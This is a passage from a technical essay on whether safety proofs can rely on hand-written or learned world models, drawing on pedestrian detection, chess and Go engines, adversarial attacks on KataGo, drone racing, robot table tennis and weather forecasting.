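with further conditions that the parts differ and connect properly, and that the figure is standing. This excludes a person in a wheelchair, a person with one arm and a person whose head is behind a parked van. It also lets in a mannequin in a shop window. A looser condition, such as being under eight feet tall, covers nearly every pedestrian but also most other things in the street. Repairing the list of exceptions would not be enough, because the formula refers to legs and heads, and a computer that receives only pixels needs definitions of those as well. Nobody has one for "leg" any more than for "pedestrian".

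*CAMUS* (2019) describes the same problem from the verifier's side. Stating formally that a network has found all the pedestrians in an image requires a formal account of which pixels show pedestrians, and such an account would already solve the task. HOG had no definition of a person either, only a set of measurements and weights that usually gave the right answer, so safety engineers lost very little that they could have proved when learned features replaced designed ones.

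### Where a formal model meets the camera

The workshop robot described earlier needed no vision because the person stood in a fixed, marked zone. If the engineers now want the zone to follow the person around the room, the brake model stays the same, but the proof also depends on the person's position, which comes from a camera with a learned network.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, separate two parts of a world model for this reason. The *domain model* describes how things behave, such as how an arm brakes or how fast people walk, and engineers can write it by hand. The *local model* describes what is currently present and where. The system builds it from sensor data, increasingly with machine learning. Bloomfield and Rushby write that "it does no good to run safety checks against a faulty model", however carefully engineers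 have verified the checks.

The requirement resembles the soundness condition for the model itself. Let *s* be the true state of the workshop, *I* the camera image, and *P*(*I*) the set of states that the vision system reports as possible. The proof applies to the real workshop only if *s* ∈ *P*(*I*) for every image the camera can produce in state *s*. Suppose the person stands still and the system always locates them to within 10 centimetres. The engineers can then add this error to the 12.5 centimetres needed for braking and start braking at 22.5 centimetres. But if the network fails to detect the person, *P*(*I*) leaves out the true state and no extra distance helps. Proving that this never happens requires a formal account of how people appear in images.

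The history of vision does count against safety proofs here, because even an excellent hand-written domain model would get its inputs from a learned component whose accuracy people can test but can't at present prove. Perception errors have contributed to fatal accidents with self-driving cars. Bloomfield and Rushby call proposals for guaranteed safe AI "speculative" and prefer to surround learned components with simpler safeguards.

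One option is to choose a specification that requires less recognition. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* suggests replacing "pedestrian" with "obstacle", since a car that avoids every obstacle also avoids every pedestrian, and conventional processing of radar and laser signals can detect obstacles. Similarly, an unmanned aircraft that has to stay inside a given block of airspace needs only a conventional navigation system. However, a simpler specification can make a system too cautious. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, a car's main system correctly recognises a cardboard box and would drive over it, but the emergency system detects an unidentified obstruction and brakes hard. The simpler specification also fails if a collision is unavoidable and the car must choose what to hit.

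Other researchers keep the richer concepts but use a simulator or a learned model to define them. *CAMUS* proposes including a simulator in the proof, so that a pedestrian is whatever the simulator draws as one. *Generate and Verify* (2020) uses a learned image generator for a similar purpose, which lets the proof cover a range of meaningful scenes but makes it partly statistical. In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a second network defines what a stop sign is. The verifier can then prove that the driving network brakes whenever the second network recognises a stop sign, but the proof still holds if both networks overlook the same dirty sign. All three approaches give the verifier precise definitions, but they do not show whether the simulator, generator or second network matches real streets.

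### An attempt to verify a vision network

What researchers usually try to prove about a vision network is much weaker than accuracy. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) describes the standard property. Take a reference image *x* and a small number ε, and show that the network *f* gives the same answer for every image *x′* in which no pixel differs from *x* by more than ε:

if |*x′ᵢ* − *xᵢ*| ≤ ε for every pixel *i*, then *f*(*x′*) = *f*(*x*)

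Such a proof covers infinitely many images, but they are a tiny fraction of all possible images, and nearly all look like the original with some noise. If the network was wrong about *x*, the proof shows that it is wrong about all of them in the same way. Verification works better for aircraft collision avoidance networks because their inputs are a few quantities, such as distance and heading, for which engineers can state the right answer.

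*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) studies a case closer to real use, a network that reports whether a runway is visible from an approaching aircraft. The goal is to prove that the network's answer stays the same when the camera's viewpoint shifts within given limits. (A homography is the distortion of a flat scene caused by such a shift.) To keep the proof manageable, the researchers shrank every image to 32×32 pixels. They also replaced the task of locating the runway with a yes-or-no question, and left out images in which the runway covered between 1 and 25 pixels. They tried to verify the property only around images that the network classified correctly.

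They adapted the classifier from a model used in the annual competition for neural network verifiers described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). That model has on the order of 100,000 parameters. The DINOv3 transformer in the outdoor-scene comparison has 840 million, several thousand times as many, and its images contain 576 times as many pixels. The runway network is also far smaller than the network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012.

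Researchers have tried to verify larger networks by proving less about them. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) studied a network from Audi that turns camera images into the next point a car should steer towards. Because such networks can have millions of neurons, the researchers analysed only the layers near the output, under an assumption about what the earlier layers produce. They also trained an extra component to recognise the road conditions in the specification, because nobody could write those conditions as constraints on pixels.

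Verifiers will probably keep scaling to larger networks. But Bloomfield and Rushby point out that safety engineers care most about whether the network perceives the scene correctly, not whether it is robust. A proof that a runway classifier gives the same answer when its input changes slightly doesn't establish that there is a runway, and a much faster verifier would not change that.

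## Chess and Go: given rules, learned models and what search needs

Chess and Go are two of the four fields from which Sutton drew the bitter lesson. In both, programs that learned by playing against themselves overtook programs built on human expertise. A game program relies on knowledge of both strategy and the rules. Strategy includes, for example, the principle that a king is usually safer behind its own pawns. The rules specify which moves are legal, what position each move leads to and who has won. They are a world model because they determine what would happen if a player made a given move. Learning replaced hand-written strategy first, and the programs that did this still used hand-written rules to look ahead.

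### From Deep Blue to AlphaZero

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe the design that Deep Blue, with its thousands of features, shared with later programs such as Stockfish, which won a computer chess world championship in 2016. People choose features such as material, pawn structure and king safety, and set a weight for each, partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning. The program scores a position *s* as

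*v*(*s*) = *w* · *φ*(*s*)

where *φ*(*s*) lists the features and *w* the weights. (HOG used the same kind of linear score to detect pedestrians.) The program then looks ahead with alpha-beta search, which assumes that each side will pick its best move and skips lines of play that cannot affect the result. Stockfish also had an opening book and an endgame tablebase, a table that gives the best move in every position with six pieces or fewer, and in some with seven.

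Go was harder to treat in this way. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, no scientist found good rules of thumb for it. DeepMind's AlphaGo therefore learned from databases of human games at first, and its successor AlphaGo Zero learned only from games against itself. Both programs had built-in knowledge that rotating or reflecting a Go position does not change its value.

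AlphaZero was a more general version for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). Its neural network takes a position and returns a probability *p* for each move and an expected result *v*. The program looks ahead with Monte Carlo tree search, which follows many promising lines of play and averages the network's evaluations along them. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

(*z* − *v*)² − *π* · log *p*

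plus a small penalty on large weights. Here *z* is the actual result of the game (1, 0 or −1) and *π* is the share of the search spent on each move. The network thus learns to predict who will win and which moves the search will favour, and a better network makes the next search stronger.

After training for nine hours on 44 million games against itself, AlphaZero played 100 chess games against Stockfish, winning 28 and drawing 72. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. In Go, AlphaZero had no built-in symmetries and won 60 of 100 games against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had them. This fits Sutton's remark about symmetries, although the two programs also differed in other ways.

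AlphaZero nevertheless had perfect knowledge of the rules. It used them to work out the position after each move, to recognise the end of a game and to score it. The rules also determined the form of the network's inputs and outputs, and the program set the probability of every illegal move to zero. AlphaZero therefore combined a learned policy with an exact, hand-written world model, much as Dalrymple and colleagues propose for safety. Its success is no evidence against hand-written models, though it is strong evidence against hand-written strategy. Rawat (2026) argues in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that reinforcement learning's successes have depended on accurate simulators, and gives board games as an example of a domain where one is easy to build.

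### A model trained to predict value

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, removed the rules from the search too. Their program, MuZero, has three learned parts. The first, *h*, turns what the program observes, such as a Go board, into a list of numbers called a hidden state. The second, *g*, takes a hidden state and a possible move and returns an immediate reward and the next hidden state. The third, *f*, takes any hidden state and returns move probabilities and an expected result:

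*s*⁰ = *h*(observations)
(*rᵏ*, *sᵏ*) = *g*(*sᵏ*⁻¹, *aᵏ*)
(*pᵏ*, *vᵏ*) = *f*(*sᵏ*)

In training, the model starts from a position in a recorded game and follows the moves actually played for five steps. At each step, the training procedure compares the predicted reward with the real one, the predicted value with the result of the game, and the predicted policy with the moves the search ranked highest. It never compares the hidden state with the board, so the hidden state can leave out a piece that has no effect on these three predictions.

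MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. In Go, its learned model supported search as well as the exact rules did, even when the program searched for ten seconds a move instead of the tenth of a second used in training. On 57 Atari video games, where the program had only the screen as input, it beat the previous best method in 42. More search helped less on Atari than in Go, and Schrittwieser and colleagues thought this was probably because the model was less accurate.

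No learned model can be more accurate than the exact rules, so premise 1 of the objection is false for board games. MuZero showed that a learned model can be as good as the exact rules for choosing moves, and that the same method works where nobody has supplied the rules. In board games, MuZero still depended partly on the rules, because it received the list of legal moves in the current position and learned from games in which a hand-written program enforced the rules.

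| Program | How to play well | The rules |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue (1997) | Hand-designed features | Hand-written |
| AlphaGo (2016) | Learned, at first from human games | Hand-written |
| AlphaZero (2017) | Learned from self-play | Hand-written |
| MuZero (2019) | Learned from self-play | Learned for looking ahead, hand-written for running the games and listing the legal moves in the current position |

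The idea behind MuZero's training is *value equivalence*. Let *v*^π(*s*) be the total reward that policy π would really collect from state *s*, and *v̂*^π(*s*) the total that the model predicts. The model is value-equivalent for a set of policies Π if

*v̂*^π(*s*) = *v*^π(*s*) for every state *s* and every policy π in Π

A model that meets this condition for every deterministic policy is good enough to find the best policy, but it can still be useless for a safety proof. Suppose the workshop robot earns a reward for each part it delivers. Two routes that deliver the same parts in the same time have the same value, so a value-equivalent model may represent them identically, even if one takes the arm through the zone where the person stands. The verifier then cannot express the specification in the model's terms. The engineers could subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the arm enters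 the zone, so that the model would have to represent whether it does. But the model would then have to be accurate for policies that enter the zone, and a sensible training run includes few such policies.

### How MuZero's model handles unfamiliar actions

In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues tested whether MuZero's models are value-equivalent. They trained 80 MuZero agents on three tasks with known dynamics: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and playing the Atari game *Breakout*. They then compared each model's predicted reward for a sequence of actions with the reward the sequence would actually earn.

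The predictions were close to correct for a step or two, but the error grew over longer sequences, even for the policy that had produced the training data. When He and colleagues ranked all the possible sequences of a few actions by how likely the agent was to choose them, the least likely sequences had the largest errors. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training badly misjudged the better policies that the same agents learned later.

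MuZero plays well despite this because its search mostly avoids unfamiliar actions. At each step of the search it picks the action *a* with the highest value of

*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *c* · *p*(*a*) · √*N* / (1 + *n*(*a*))

Here *Q* is the average value found so far, *N* the number of visits to the state, *n*(*a*) the number of times the search has tried the action, *p*(*a*) the probability the policy network assigns it, and *c* a slowly changing factor. An action with a very small *p*(*a*) gets few visits, and the model's predictions are most accurate for actions with a high *p*(*a*). When He and colleagues replaced *p*(*a*) with equal probabilities, planning with the learned model failed completely in the spacecraft task and in *Breakout*. In the pole task it did much worse than the same search with the true dynamics.

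These were small tasks, and in Go, MuZero's normal search did as well with the learned model as with the exact rules. But that search favours familiar moves, so the comparison does not show how accurate the model is after other moves.

A verifier doesn't have the same protection, because it has to judge whatever policy the AI system proposes, and the more capable the system, the less its plans may resemble anything in the model's training data. Rejecting every unfamiliar plan would be safe, but it could make the guarantee vacuous. Averaging out the model's errors doesn't help either. Silver and colleagues suggest that Monte Carlo tree search suits neural networks because their errors tend to cancel out over many lines of play, while alpha-beta search passes the largest errors up to the final decision. A safety proof is closer to alpha-beta search, because it depends on the worst case. The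 proof is worthless if the model wrongly treats even one harmful outcome in a thousand as harmless, although the average hardly changes.

People may also want to check a new specification against an old model. Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) studied a similar problem in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*. An agent first learns that one goal is worth 4 points and another 2. The first goal's value then drops to 1, and the agent gets new experience only near that goal. An agent with a good general model should now head for the second goal from almost everywhere. PlaNet and DreamerV2, two systems that learn models from images, adapted poorly, and earlier researchers had found the same of MuZero.

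Wan and colleagues traced one cause with small tabular models. A model that predicts only the next state from the current state and action can be used with any policy. A model that predicts two steps ahead from the first action alone also depends on how the second action was chosen, and therefore on the policy that produced its data. They thought MuZero's difficulty came partly from how it updates its values, so its world model may not be the main cause. But the model *M*(*x*, *u*) that a verifier uses in a safety proof must still not depend on the policy used to collect the data.

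### Learning the rules of chess from games

A learned model of chess can be checked against the game's actual rules. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 transformers of 86 million parameters to continue chess games written as lists of moves, without giving them the rules. The models trained on the most data chose a legal move 99.75% to 99.98% of the time on test games.

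Balogh and Jelasity then had each network play against programs that chose legal moves to provoke an illegal reply. All 24 networks made illegal moves, and most did so in nearly every game against the most effective of these programs. One network trained on 16 million human games did better, failing in just under 40% of games that began from familiar openings, but it failed in 86% of games that began with 60 random legal moves. More data reliably reduced the errors, as Sutton would expect, and these networks are small by current standards.

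Balogh and Jelasity tested whether every move the network chooses is legal. A verifier instead needs the model to include every legal move the opponent could make. A model could pass their test but omit *en passant*, a rare kind of pawn capture, and a verifier using it might then prove that a pawn was safe when the opponent could take it. Balogh and Jelasity cite a 1967 result that no method can learn a complete and correct model from example sequences alone, even for systems much simpler than chess. A short hand-written program can generate all the legal moves in chess and no illegal ones, and language models can now write such programs from a description of the rules.

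### Chess without search

A program would not need a world model to look ahead if its network could play perfectly without search. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how close a network could get. They used Stockfish 16 to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in positions from 10 million human games, which gave 15.3 billion estimates. They then trained a 270-million-parameter transformer to predict these estimates. To play, the transformer evaluates each legal move once and picks the one it rates highest.

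It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 against people in fast online games, but did less well against other programs. In a tournament rated on a separate scale, it scored 2299, compared with 2470 for AlphaZero, 2858 for Leela Chess Zero (an open-source program based on AlphaZero's principles) and 2935 for Stockfish. By the usual formula, a player rated 636 below its opponent, as it was against Stockfish, can expect to win about 2.5% of the available game points. Search accounted for much of the difference, since without it AlphaZero's value network scored 1992 and Leela's scored 2418.

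The transformer still depended on search and on hand-written rules. Its training data came from roughly 8,900 days of computation by Stockfish, which uses search, and a hand-written program supplied the legal moves. It also received only the current board as input, so it couldn't detect when a position was about to occur for the third time, which makes the game a draw. Ruoss and colleagues had to add a workaround. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a network of similar size that was trained to play well rather than to imitate a search engine. This network recognises some fortresses, which are defensive positions that the stronger side cannot break down.

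The strongest programs still combine learning with search. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) calls Stockfish 17 the best chess engine of its time. Stockfish still uses alpha-beta search, but it now evaluates positions with a small neural network designed for speed. In version 16, this network learned from the evaluations of an earlier Stockfish that used human chess knowledge. Sutton could fairly cite both the search and the learned evaluation as support for his argument. The rules of chess are still hand-written, and replacing them with learned rules would gain nothing.

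### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

KataGo is an open-source Go program that plays far better than any person. It learns from self-play, like AlphaZero, and looks ahead using the exact rules, but its developer also gave it some hand-engineered inputs, such as a marker for stones that a player can capture in a "ladder" sequence. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents solely to beat it.

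The researchers' first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass while the attacker was ahead on points, which ended the game. The researchers then wrote a rule that barred KataGo from passing until passing could no longer change the result. The attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games, and the rule weakened KataGo only slightly, if at all.

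A second attacker, trained against KataGo with this rule in place, found a different weakness. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo often estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until a move or so before the capture. The attacker won 97% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions a move, which is enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined 10 million positions a move, which can take more than an hour on good home hardware. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

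The attacker played poor Go and lost to amateurs. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the trick from its games and, without a computer's help, beat a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server more than 90% of the time. Others later used the trick against several more strong programs.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions that contained such rings. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two of their own. In one, they trained KataGo and an attacker against each other for nine rounds. In the other, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer, in case convolution caused the weakness. Each defence worked well against old attackers, but the researchers could train new ones that beat it.

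| Defence | Positions examined per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions (December 2023 version) | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions (May 2024 version) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 91% came from a new attack that led KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, after which the rule against repeating a position prevented it from recapturing. The other attackers in the table used variations on the ring. Tseng and colleagues found that the defences made attacks require more compute, and thought that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work.

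These results count against using task performance as a measure of safety. Go should have been a favourable case, because the program is far better than people and its opponent can only place stones or pass. The results also count against relying too heavily on an accurate world model. KataGo had a perfect one, but its search covered only a tiny part of the possible continuations and relied on a learned evaluation for the rest. The attackers steered play to positions where that evaluation was wrong.

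A proof would have to cover every reply the opponent could make. Chess endgame tablebases do this for positions with few pieces by working backwards from every possible ending, so their evaluations hold against any opponent. Nobody can do the same for all of Go, which has about 10¹⁷² positions. A narrower guarantee can take little work. The rule about passing needed only a condition under which passing cannot change the result, but it gave no protection against the ring attack, which the researchers discovered only by training another opponent.

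## Robots trained inside hand-built physics simulators

Programmers can write down the rules of chess exactly, but they can only approximate the physics of a racing drone or a spinning ball. Roboticists do this with a physics engine, a program that uses the equations of mechanics to calculate how bodies move and collide. In drone racing and table tennis, neural networks trained in physics engines have outperformed hand-designed controllers and beaten human champions and professionals. A physics engine is a hand-engineered world model, so these robots, like AlphaZero, combine a learned policy with a hand-written model.

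### Planning with a model and learning inside one

A common hand-designed approach is model predictive control. The controller has a model *f* that predicts the robot's next state from its current state *x* and a command *u*. It looks for the series of commands with the lowest total cost over the next *n* steps:

minimise *c*(*x*₀, *u*₀) + … + *c*(*xₙ*₋₁, *uₙ*₋₁), where *xₖ*₊₁ = *f*(*xₖ*, *uₖ*)

The robot might compute the series of commands that minimizes its distance from a planned path. It carries out only the first command or so, measures its new state and solves the problem again. Frequent replanning corrects for small errors in the model before they build up.

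People usually write *f* from physics, but a robot can also learn it. *Data Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Legged Robots* (2019) describes a legged robot that fits a model to records of its own movements and plans with it in this way. As with MuZero, such a model is reliable only near its training data. Elsewhere, according to the paper, the planner may choose actions that look good only because of the model's errors. The remedy is to run the planner on the robot, add the new records and retrain, which improves the model in the situations the planner tends to reach. This works for walking, but a safety proof requires finding mistakes before the robot makes them.

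With reinforcement learning in simulation, most of the computation happens before the robot moves. A policy network tries out commands in the physics engine, often for many millions of steps, and training adjusts it to earn more reward. Because the engine differs from reality, researchers often randomise its physical parameters, such as drag or motor strength. If *ξ* stands for one random draw of these parameters, training looks for the policy π that maximises

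E*_ξ*[total reward of π in the simulator with parameters *ξ*]

When researchers randomise drag in the simulator, a policy that depends on one exact value will do badly on most draws. They can also randomise the scene's appearance. In *Deep Drone Racing* (2019), a policy trained on simulated images handled changes in lighting and visual distractions better than one trained only on real data.

### Why learned controllers won at drone racing

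*Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero and colleagues, 2023) compared three controllers for the same racing drone. All three relied on the same simple hand-written model of its motion. The first calculated the fastest possible trajectory in advance, which took hours, and then tracked it with model predictive control. The second, contouring control, followed a rougher path and balanced speed against deviation from it during flight. The third was a neural network trained in simulation with rewards for progress through the gates. The table gives average lap times and success rates.

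| Test | Tracking the fastest trajectory | Contouring control | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model, with variations in thrust and drag | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| More realistic simulator | 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real drone | 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

The first controller crashed the real drone immediately after launch. Its trajectory used the motors' full power all the way round, so the drone had none left to correct its course when reality differed from the model. The optimiser had exploited a flaw in the simulator, because its plan was the fastest in the model partly by leaving no margin for the model to be wrong. Other researchers had earlier made such a trajectory work by planning with less thrust than the motors could deliver. All their flights succeeded, but a lap took 6.12 seconds, 14% longer than with the learned policy,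 a delay that would matter in racing but might not in delivery work.

Learned policies can also fail when the simulated physics changes. Song and colleagues trained a network to make a drone track the fastest trajectory, and it flew well in a simple model but failed in a more realistic one. When they used the same algorithm but rewarded progress through the gates, the network succeeded in both models, even without randomised parameters in training. They concluded that reinforcement learning did better because it could pursue the real goal directly instead of following a planned trajectory. This supports Sutton's view that structure people build into a controller eventually holds it back. It is not evidence against hand-written physics models, because the successful network learned to fly in one.

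### Swift and its successors

Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, describe Swift, a drone that raced three human champions using only its own sensors. One network finds the corners of the gates in the camera image. A conventional filter combines them with motion estimates to work out where the drone is, and a small policy network then chooses the commands. The policy trained for 50 minutes on a single workstation, in a simulator that calculates acceleration as

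d*v*/d*t* = (thrust + aerodynamic force + correction) / *m* + *g*

People chose the form of the first two terms and then fitted the coefficients to flight data. Thrust, for example, grows with the square of propeller speed. The simulator also models the battery's voltage and the software that drives the motors.

Instead of randomising the physics, Swift's developers measured where the simulator went wrong. They flew the drone for about 50 seconds while a motion-capture system recorded its true position, then trained the policy further with learned corrections. The correction to the physics is just an average of the errors at the five most similar moments in the recordings. Sutton complains that no simulation will contain the friction and wear in a robot's motors. He is right about the equations, but less than a minute of measurement corrected much of the error for one drone on one track.

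Swift won 15 of 25 races: five of nine against Alex Vanover, four of seven against Thomas Bitmatta and six of nine against Marvin Schaepper. Its best time for three laps was 17.465 seconds, compared with 17.956 for Vanover, the fastest human pilot. The human pilots had practised on the track for a week. Swift reacted in 40 milliseconds and they took about 220, but its camera took only a quarter as many pictures a second as theirs. In its ten defeats, Swift hit the opponent four times, hit a gate four times and was slower twice.

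Swift did not detect its opponents. Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of this omission in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. In simulated races between four copies of a policy that had trained alone, the drones had an 85% chance of colliding at the first gate because they all chose the same racing line. The researchers then trained a policy against a varied pool of opponents. Three drones with this policy raced Schaepper and on average completed 92% of the course before any crash, compared with 58% for him. The drones had trained in a simulator in which the researchers had modelled the air that each drone pushes down on the others, although the paper describes them as learning the physics of interaction from experience and not from equations.

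Those drones got their positions from motion capture. Without it, results against human pilots have been closer. In *MonoRace*, Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026) report that their single-camera drone won a competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025, knocking out three human world champions. In *On Your Own* (2025), the human pilot was faster, with a best lap of 5.04 seconds against the drone's 5.60. DroneDJ (2026) reported that the world champion Minchan Kim beat an autonomous drone by five races to four, after the drone clipped a gate in the last race.

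### A crude model of table tennis rubber

The soft rubber on a table tennis racket is difficult to simulate. *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis* (D'Ambrosio, Abeyruwan and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google DeepMind robot trained in the physics engine MuJoCo, which modeled the rubber crudely as two joints at right angles, each with a spring and a damper. The researchers adjusted the joints' stiffness until policies carried over well to the real robot. One set of contact parameters did not fit both topspin and underspin, so the simulator switched between two sets depending on the incoming ball.

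The model was good enough for amateur play. The robot won 13 of 29 matches, beating every beginner and 55% of the intermediate players but losing to all of the most advanced players. Its policies typically returned more than 80% of balls in simulation. They returned fewer in reality, often because the ball landed just past the end of the table. The researchers therefore used real play to correct the robot's estimates of its own skills.

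The researchers recorded the ball's position, speed and spin in real play, starting with people playing each other, and began each simulated rally from one of these records instead of writing a model of the opponent's shots. Over seven rounds of training and play with more than 50 people, the collection grew to about 14,000 shots. The robot therefore learned from both hand-written physics and recorded human behaviour. This fits Rezende's suggestion that the bitter lesson applies more where knowledge is hard to express mathematically.

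Playing professionals required better physics. Conti, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Physics Models for Sim-to-Real Transfer in Professional-Level Robot Table Tennis*, describe the simulator behind Ace, a robot from Sony. The ball's flight follows a standard equation:

*m a* = −½ *C*_D *ρ A* |*v*| *v* − *C*_M *ρ V* (*v* × *ω*) + *m g*

The first term on the right is air resistance, the second is the sideways or vertical force caused by spin *ω*, and the third is gravity. *ρ* is the density of air, and *A* and *V* are the ball's cross-section and volume. The most common earlier model treats the coefficients *C*_D and *C*_M as constants. Conti and colleagues let them vary with speed and spin, and fitted them to data from 277 games. For the racket, they kept simple collision equations and added a small neural network to correct them.

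Together these changes reduced the median error in predicting where a returned ball would land from 37 centimetres to 15. Conti and colleagues describe this as the difference between just returning the ball and being able to aim it. According to Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026), Ace played eight professionals between February and April 2026 and won at least one match against seven of them, including the Olympic silver medallist Miu Hirano. Several of the matches were internal and had no outside umpires. The wins can't be credited to the physics alone, because Sony also installed stronger motors and roughly doubled the size of the policy network, which substantially improved its results in training.

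### Video models as simulators

Robots that handle objects often learn by copying human demonstrations, so nobody has to simulate the task. D'Ambrosio and colleagues call this method, imitation learning, the prevalent choice where people can record demonstrations, for example by steering the robot remotely. However, it usually takes many demonstrations per task, and they may not cover every important situation.

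Testing such a policy is slow because somebody has to reset the scene after each attempt. Researchers have therefore begun to test policies inside learned video world models, which predict what the robot's camera would see next. *RoboWorld* (2026) does this without a physical robot. The policy chooses an action based on an image, the video model generates the next image, and the cycle repeats. A second model that interprets images and text then scores how far the robot got with its task. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, reports that researchers also use learned simulators to train policies by reinforcement learning.

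Video world models are already useful for comparing policies. The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) finds that predicted success rates do not always match real ones but still help to rank policies. The rankings can also be wrong. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), some video models ranked a policy called Octo above one called OpenVLA when they generated images in only two refinement steps, although OpenVLA does better on real robots. Models that had also learned to predict how a scene changes over time still ranked the two correctly. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) found that the best models for evaluating policies are not simply those with the most photorealistic frames.

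*ProWorld* (2026) describes an error that is more serious for safety, the interaction hallucination. The robot's gripper misses an object, but the video model shows the object rising with the gripper. Such errors make a policy look more successful than it is. *ProWorld* reduces them by adding simulated failures to the model's training.

Physics engines are no longer the only practical simulators for robots. Their use is probably declining first in tasks with many different objects, where writing a model of each would take a lot of work. They are still used for fast sports. Ace and the racing drones of 2026 learned in hand-written physics, though Ace's simulator also uses learned corrections. None of these results for video models comes from a comparison with a physics engine on the same task, so they don't show which is better. Conti and colleagues argue that purely learned models of ball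 flight are unreliable for rare shots or shots an opponent has designed to be difficult. If so, more data from ordinary play would not be enough to replace the equations.

### What a proof would need from these simulators

None of these simulators comes with a bound on its error. Bahnam and colleagues found that their simulator predicted real lap times closely but crash rates less accurately. It was good enough to train a champion, but not to estimate the crash rate, which a safety engineer would ask for first. The simulator did not accurately model the errors the drone made in estimating its position from camera images, and those errors caused some of the real crashes.

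Randomised parameters serve a different purpose from the range of braking values in the workshop example, though the two look similar. Training rewards good average performance over the range, so the policy may still fail in parts of it. When Bahnam and colleagues varied all the parameters by up to 30%, their networks crashed or otherwise failed in about one in ten simulated runs. A proof would have to cover every combination of parameter values. The range may also be too narrow. On the drone's fastest real lap, the measured forces and motor speeds sometimes went beyond the 30% limits. The drone finished, but a proof that assumed those limits would not have applied to that lap.

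To turn a simulator into a sound model, engineers need an error bound, a number ε such that the real next state is always within ε of the predicted one. The verifier can then account for every state within that distance. Conti and colleagues report percentiles, which are much weaker. A quarter of the returned balls landed more than 25 centimetres from the prediction. Predictions were worst for balls that struck the racket far from its centre, and a skilled opponent will look for shots that the robot handles badly.

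A bound is easier to get when the specification concerns something simpler. For example, proving that the racket never crosses the net requires limits on the arm and its motors, but hardly depends on the racket's rubber. The crude model might therefore be adequate for the robot's safety case, even though the robot lost to advanced players after training in it.

Where engineers have no bound they can rely on, they can add a runtime monitor, a component that compares predictions with measurements during operation and hands over to a backup controller when they diverge. Ace's simulator has a related safeguard. It calculates the result of a racket contact as

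prediction = equations + *β* · learned correction

where *β* falls towards zero as the contact becomes less like those in the training data. This prevents the network from making wild guesses about unfamiliar shots, but the equations that remain have no error bound either.

A monitor also needs enough time to act and a backup controller that can still recover the robot. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers the width of a 1.5-metre racing gate in 54 milliseconds. In Song and colleagues' test, the drone that took off at full thrust had no spare power for a backup controller to use. A slower robot, such as the workshop arm, could stop instead.

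## Weather forecasting: learned models against physical simulation

Learned models and physical simulations compete in weather forecasting, whereas in robotics the two work together because learned policies are trained in hand-written physics simulators. A physical simulation and a neural network can start from the same estimate of today's atmosphere and predict the same quantities, so forecasters can score both. They are simple world models, because nobody controls the weather and the models only have to predict what comes next.

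### How a physical forecast works

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs the leading physical model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). The IFS divides the atmosphere into cells and uses the laws of motion, heat and moisture to calculate how wind, temperature and humidity change in each cell over a short time step. *WP-MIP* (McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of models from weather services around the world, lists a version with cells about 9 kilometres wide, 137 vertical levels and steps of 450 seconds. A ten-day forecast takes 1,920 of these steps.

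Many important processes are smaller than a grid cell. A rising cloud may be only a kilometre across, so the equations on the grid can't represent it. Scientists therefore add formulas, called parametrisations, that estimate the average effect of such clouds from the conditions in the cell. These formulas come partly from theory and partly from fitting to measurements.

The program also needs a starting state, and no instrument measures every cell. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) explains that the centre combines observations from satellites, weather stations and aircraft with a short forecast from the model itself. This is data assimilation, and its result is the *analysis*. In the simplest case, with one temperature to estimate, suppose the short forecast gives *f* with error variance *B* and a thermometer gives *y* with error variance *R*. The best estimate is

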